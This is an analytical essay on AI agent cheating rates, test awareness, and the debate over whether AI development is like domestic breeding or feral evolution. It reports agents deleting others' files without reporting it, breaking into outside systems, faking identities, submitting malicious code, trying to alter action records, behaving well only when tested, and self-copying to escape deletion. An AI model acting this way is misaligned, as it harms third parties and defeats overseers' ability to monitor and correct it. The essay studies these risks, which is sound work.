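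The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a cheating test that covers 20 models and a wider range of work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case from the test, in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent overreached but gained nothing for itself, so the test's cheating rates are only indirect evidence about resource seeking.

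| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened sandbox | 3.1% (Claude Mythos 5.2) | 39% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| UK cybersecurity tasks | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Everyday agent tasks | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The wide range in the last row shows that capable agents don't inevitably cheat. The UK institute concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model. Training can increase cheating, because a shortcut that passes the check earns the same reward as honest work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

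Developers can also select against this behavior. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack in July, and by November an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate of the 20. This shows that a company can quickly go from a notorious failure to a low measured rate. It doesn't prove that OpenAI corrected the problem on purpose, because the models differ in many other ways.

Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once if a business uses it 100 times, assuming the runs are independent.

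Severe cases seem much rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to misbehave in this way, so four in 481 million shouldn't be read as a rate of misbehaviour. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 known cases of agents clearly acting against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

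### Behaving well when it might be a test

All these rates come from tests, and models increasingly produce text suggesting that they may be in one. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did this more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test scenarios and always behaves well when it does, but breaks out of the sandbox in 31% of the rest. Its measured breakout rate is 3.1%, which is also the rate for a model that breaks out 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. If the first model suspected a test only 10% of the time in real use, it would break out in about 28% of cases. A developer that keeps whichever version scores best could choose either model. Ofria had this problem in Avida, where programs evolved to reproduce slowly only when they were being tested.

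There is some reason to worry that today's agents seek access and resources beyond their task. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a test by the UK institute in which Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

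A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic describes, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated has little reason to be careful. That doesn't explain Mythos 5's attacks, though, because the UK institute found that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

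Developers can make tests more realistic, or check whether a model's good behaviour disappears when it shows no sign of suspecting a test. But a model may suspect a test without writing this down. The OpenAI agents tailored their behaviour to a check that didn't exist, and at least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions to get past it.

### What customers can see

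Customers could discourage such behaviour by buying other models, but they have had little information for comparing them. Most public information about the safety of models comes from the companies that make them, as InternetUA notes. Gray Swan's tracker is meant partly to help businesses compare the risks, but it is too new to have had much effect on sales. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell many agents, but their customers may be paying for ability rather than for low cheating rates.

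Whether cheating pays depends on how often customers discover it. Suppose an honest agent completes 70 jobs out of 100, and a rival also completes 70 but fakes another 15. A fake that nobody notices looks as valuable as a finished job, and each one that the customer discovers costs as much as *L* finished jobs are worth. If customers discover a share *d* of the fakes, the cheating agent looks like the better buy when

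$$1 - d > dL, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If *L* is 4, honesty gives the seller an advantage only if customers catch at least one fake in five. They would probably catch that many when the fake is a program that crashes, but perhaps not when it is a long research report.

Customers notice excessive caution much more easily than unauthorized access, because they see every request that a model refuses. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that the company says are as strong as before. Buyers can notice that improvement on the first day, but may never learn that an agent used someone else's password to finish their work. The password's owner may find out but often isn't a customer, as when agents that Hugging Face hadn't deployed broke into its systems.

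## The dispute over whether AI is bred or runs wild

Since 2023, a small group of philosophers, biologists and AI researchers has argued about whether AI is more like a domesticated animal, whose breeding people control, or a wild one, such as a rat. Developers decide which models to copy, so a developer that discovers its agents breaking into other companies' computers can retrain or withdraw them. The group has also argued about whether competition between companies could end that control.

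### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks started the dispute with an argument that has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Agents will vary because armies, advertisers and car designers want different things from them, and new agents will resemble earlier ones. Some will spread further than others, because organisations that refuse to hand decisions to the most effective agents will lose to those that accept.
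2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Animals mostly help relatives or those who can return the favour, and AI systems that had overtaken people would have little reason of either kind to help them.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so he expects it to generally do better. He also expects people to keep agents that are tightly built into their daily operations and switch off those that are easy to remove, which would favour agents that make themselves hard to remove.

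The example about the law has the same weakness as Gwern's proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because extra options can also lead to serious mistakes, such as breaking the law and getting caught.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense without knowing anything about genes, and so were the parasites in Tierra. He separates selfishness from power-seeking, because an agent that hoards resources may leave fewer successors than one that spends them on creating new agents. He also doubts that a machine obsessed with making paperclips, the standard example of instrumental convergence, would last long among rivals without such an obsession. His argument could therefore succeed without showing that selection produces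 planners (step 2).

### Dogs and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. They deny that this tells us much about the result. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development differs from the evolution of most wild animals on at least four:

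| Dimension | Most wild animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of inherited traits | Parents | Earlier versions and rivals' products |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Origin of variation | Undirected mutation | Engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

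They consider the last one the most important. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Owners often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. Dogs therefore competed hard to reproduce, and the competition favoured docility.

A domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe. Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection: a broad one that includes breeding when he argues that AI will undergo it, and a narrow one limited to blind selection when he predicts that AI will be selfish.

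The accusation is mostly fair, but Hendrycks answers it in an appendix. He argues that a careful developer can select against selfishness, but a careless one can build selfish agents that outcompete the careful developer's, and people may come to depend on those agents too much to withdraw them. So the disagreement is partly about whether careless developers' agents will outcompete those of careful developers.

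Aviation suggests that competition doesn't always undermine safety, since airlines compete fiercely and flying has still become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline customers have a strong reason to care about safety because they are the ones who die in crashes, while the people harmed when an AI agent oversteps its task often aren't its customers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge other differences, including that engineers understand reactors and aeroplanes far better than neural networks.

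They also concede that AI systems that began copying themselves without human supervision would have "gone feral", and that competition between such systems for money and computing time could produce the drives that Hendrycks fears. They expect many generations of this competition to produce animal-like agents that strive for dominance and resist being switched off. They describe such products of blind selection as capable of reasoning from means to ends.

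That is close to the conjecture, but it may overstate how reliably competition produces planners. Programs in Tierra and Avida competed for many generations without producing one, and most lineages of living things have survived without planning for far longer. Uncontrolled copying reliably favours whatever gets copied, which might be a planner but could equally be something more like a parasite or a tree.

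AI systems could also do the selecting themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors and points out that such design is strongly directed, unlike DNA mutation. Boudry and Friederich argue that this wouldn't be blind selection either, which seems right. But this is not very reassuring, because the foresight would belong to the AI systems, whose goals might differ from people's.

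### Whether cleverness can be bred safely

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues published their distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It closely matches the one between domesticated and feral, but they are more worried about the breeders. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, explains that farmers selected for traits, such as milk yield, that didn't affect their control over an animal's reproduction. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control farm animals.

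Trying to control such systems could also make the problem worse. Antibiotics that kill most of a bacterial population leave the resistant bacteria to multiply, and any imperfect control over AI copying would similarly favour the systems that evaded it.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a good argument against the view that intelligence automatically brings a desire for power, but it is weak evidence about agents with internet access, because a chess program can only choose among legal moves and has no resources to seize.

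The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. A company may train a model to be docile, but a social network may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry regards all of them as breeders. Medieval dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders, whose varied tastes produced many different kinds of dog. Similar variety among the people selecting AI makes it less likely that everyone will end up with the same selfish AI. He has a point, but nearly all AI customers want more work done for less money, which could push very different products towards acting with less supervision.

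Boudry published a shorter version of his case in the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Their strongest point is that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 jobs. It has a 99% chance of passing a 1,000-job test without a disaster. If customers then give it a million jobs a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 test jobs without a disaster, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

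In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. Breeders do sometimes get nasty surprises. The Lenape potato, which American breeders released in the 1960s for making crisps, turned out to contain too much of a natural poison, and they withdrew it within a few years. They could withdraw it because potatoes stay where people plant them. Dogs also differ from one another, so one dangerous dog doesn't mean there are a million more, whereas every copy of a model shares its rare failures.

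Müller and colleagues add that usefulness trades off against control, much as human review slows an agent down.

### Traits that nobody selected on purpose

Boudry doubts that today's models are deceptive in any evolutionary sense. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps its genes spread, but he says that once a model is in use, deceiving people doesn't affect whether it is copied in the future. This seems mistaken, because developers may keep a version that behaves well only in tests, as Ofria did in Avida. Eicher (2026) models this kind of selection in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* by giving each belief two values, one for how good it looks in a test and one for its real effect. In the simulation, repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs throughout a population.

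But Boudry points out that laboratories retrain models when they find them deceiving people, and that a truly Darwinian explanation would need deceptive models to beat honest ones over many generations. Nobody has shown this happening in commercial AI.

An experiment inspired by the dispute does show selection changing a trait that nobody paid for. The 20 agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* had to solve problems that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. They earned 100 units for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer, and another charged them 1 unit for each token they wrote. Over 25 rounds, averaged across ten runs of each condition, the populations changed as follows:

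| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| No selection | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

If *a* is the share of answers that are correct and *n* is the number of tokens per answer, an agent's average profit per round is

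$$100 - 500(1-a) \quad \text{with fines}, \qquad 100 - n \quad \text{with token charges}$$

With fines, an agent must get more than 80% of its answers right to make money. With token charges, correctness doesn't affect an agent's balance. An agent that writes 309 tokens a round loses 209 units each time and uses up its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth round, while one that writes 160 lasts until the seventeenth. The surviving instructions in that market included "Silence is mandatory", and agents that wrote out less of their working got more sums wrong.

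The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been strategising. The apparent rise in accuracy without selection was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in token use between the condition without selection and the market with fines.

Both sides can find support in this experiment. The outcome depended on the criteria, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but the token market produced bad arithmetic, which its designers hadn't asked for. The experiment also bears on step 2. Working through a sum isn't planning, but both use tokens, so a market that charges for thinking and doesn't check the results would probably eliminate planners too. Companies are more likely to breed planners where customers can recognise a good result and will pay for the thinking it requires.

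### Breeding for initiative

Boudry and Friederich's argument targets selfishness and does much less to rule out planning. Breeders may deliberately select for planning because it is useful, as AI companies did when they trained models on whole programming jobs. Domestication can therefore favour steps 1 and 2 while opposing step 3, at least where breeders can see resource seeking and dislike it.

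Working dogs are a rough test of whether breeders can produce animals that act independently without losing control of their breeding. Shepherds have long bred guardian dogs, such as the Maremma, that stay with a flock all night and decide for themselves when to confront a wolf. Guide dogs must refuse an order to step into the path of a car, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. These dogs act without instructions, and people have kept control of their breeding.

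Because guardian dogs act on their own initiative, they are generally less obedient than sheepdogs that work to a whistle, and many wander well beyond the land they are supposed to guard, so owners put up fences. This looks like a mild version of the trade-off between usefulness and control. Owners accept it because a dog that waited for orders would be useless at night while they slept.

Dogs are weaker evidence about what happens as AI gets better at planning. Much of a guardian dog's skill comes from inherited tendencies and early experience with sheep, and it doesn't obviously require the dog to plan by comparing possible outcomes. Thousands of years of breeding also haven't produced a dog that understands why its owner chose it, whereas some AI models can already recognise when they are being tested.

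Boudry claims that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that resource seeking, at least, can also arise as a means to a better score. Boudry might reply that this is not a lasting drive, but an agent that plans can take resources it shouldn't without such a drive.

A bred planner could also escape. Many of the millions of feral pigs in the United States descend from farm animals, and traits that farmers valued, such as large litters, have helped them spread. Feral AI would likewise start with abilities that companies had paid to develop. Because it could already plan, selection in the wild would only have to favour the planners that used this ability to get more computing power and make more copies. This seems a much shorter route to the conjecture's resource-seeking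 planner than the one from Tierra, although it depends on the planner being able to copy itself and avoid deletion.

### Software that already copies itself

Boudry says that computer viruses are the closest thing to feral AI, and that decades of them have not produced a catastrophe. The best comparison is a *worm*, a program that spreads between computers without anyone having to open a file. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that checked whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could block it by faking the reply, so it copied itself anyway one time in seven. That was often enough to severely slow thousands of machines, a large share of the internet at the time. In 2003 the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected most of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

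Neither took over the internet, because each relied on fixed methods of breaking in and could not look for new ones once administrators had closed the holes it used. Worms also evolve very little. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because the viruses replicate without any source of variation. Some change their code to hide from antivirus software, but new methods of attack generally come from human authors. The history of worms shows that people can contain software that copies itself and doesn't plan. It is much weaker evidence that they can contain software that can search for new ways in.

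Size is a better reason to expect feral AI to struggle. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours. It also needs expensive chips that their owners watch closely. An agent could avoid this by copying only its instructions and using the model through a stolen account, but the company running the model could then cut it off. A smaller model that anyone can download would be harder to stop, though probably less capable.

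Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without being told to. They don't attribute this to evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem. Boudry also thinks that AI systems will probably escape at some point and be hard to eradicate. He expects a long contest in which docile AI helps to hunt down feral AI, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That offers some reassurance about human survival, but little about the harm along the way. When Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits in 1950, it killed over 99% of those it infected. The virus later became milder, and rabbits are still plentiful there.

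### Deciding when a system can evolve

Both sides support banning the release of AI agents that copy themselves. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. A regulator would still need to know which systems the rule covers, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

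- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting or further training.
- Rewards, sales, benchmarks or survival favour some variants over others.
- It has access to outside systems, such as browsers or cloud computers.

A typical worm has all of these but varies little. The arithmetic agents had inheritance, variation and selection, but they could neither copy themselves nor reach the internet. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record how prompts, memories and models descend from earlier ones. Before release, a system would have to pass shutdown tests and meet conditions such as being unable to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

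Most of these conditions are yes-or-no rules, and the proposal gives no number for how much evolvability is too much. One candidate is the average number of further copies, *R*, that each escaped copy makes before someone deletes it. If *R* is below 1, the copies eventually die out, and the expected total from *N* escaped copies is

$$\frac{N}{1-R}$$

If *R* were 0.9, ten escaped copies would lead to about 100 in total. If *R* were above 1, the copies could keep multiplying until they ran out of computers or people found a better way to remove them. Developers could estimate *R* in a closed network, but the estimate would be too low if the system behaved differently there or later got better at avoiding deletion.

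Planning is not one of the five properties. A parasite could have all five without planning, and a planner might have almost none if it were kept on one company's computers. A developer would therefore have to test for planning separately, and be most careful with a planner whose *R* was close to 1.
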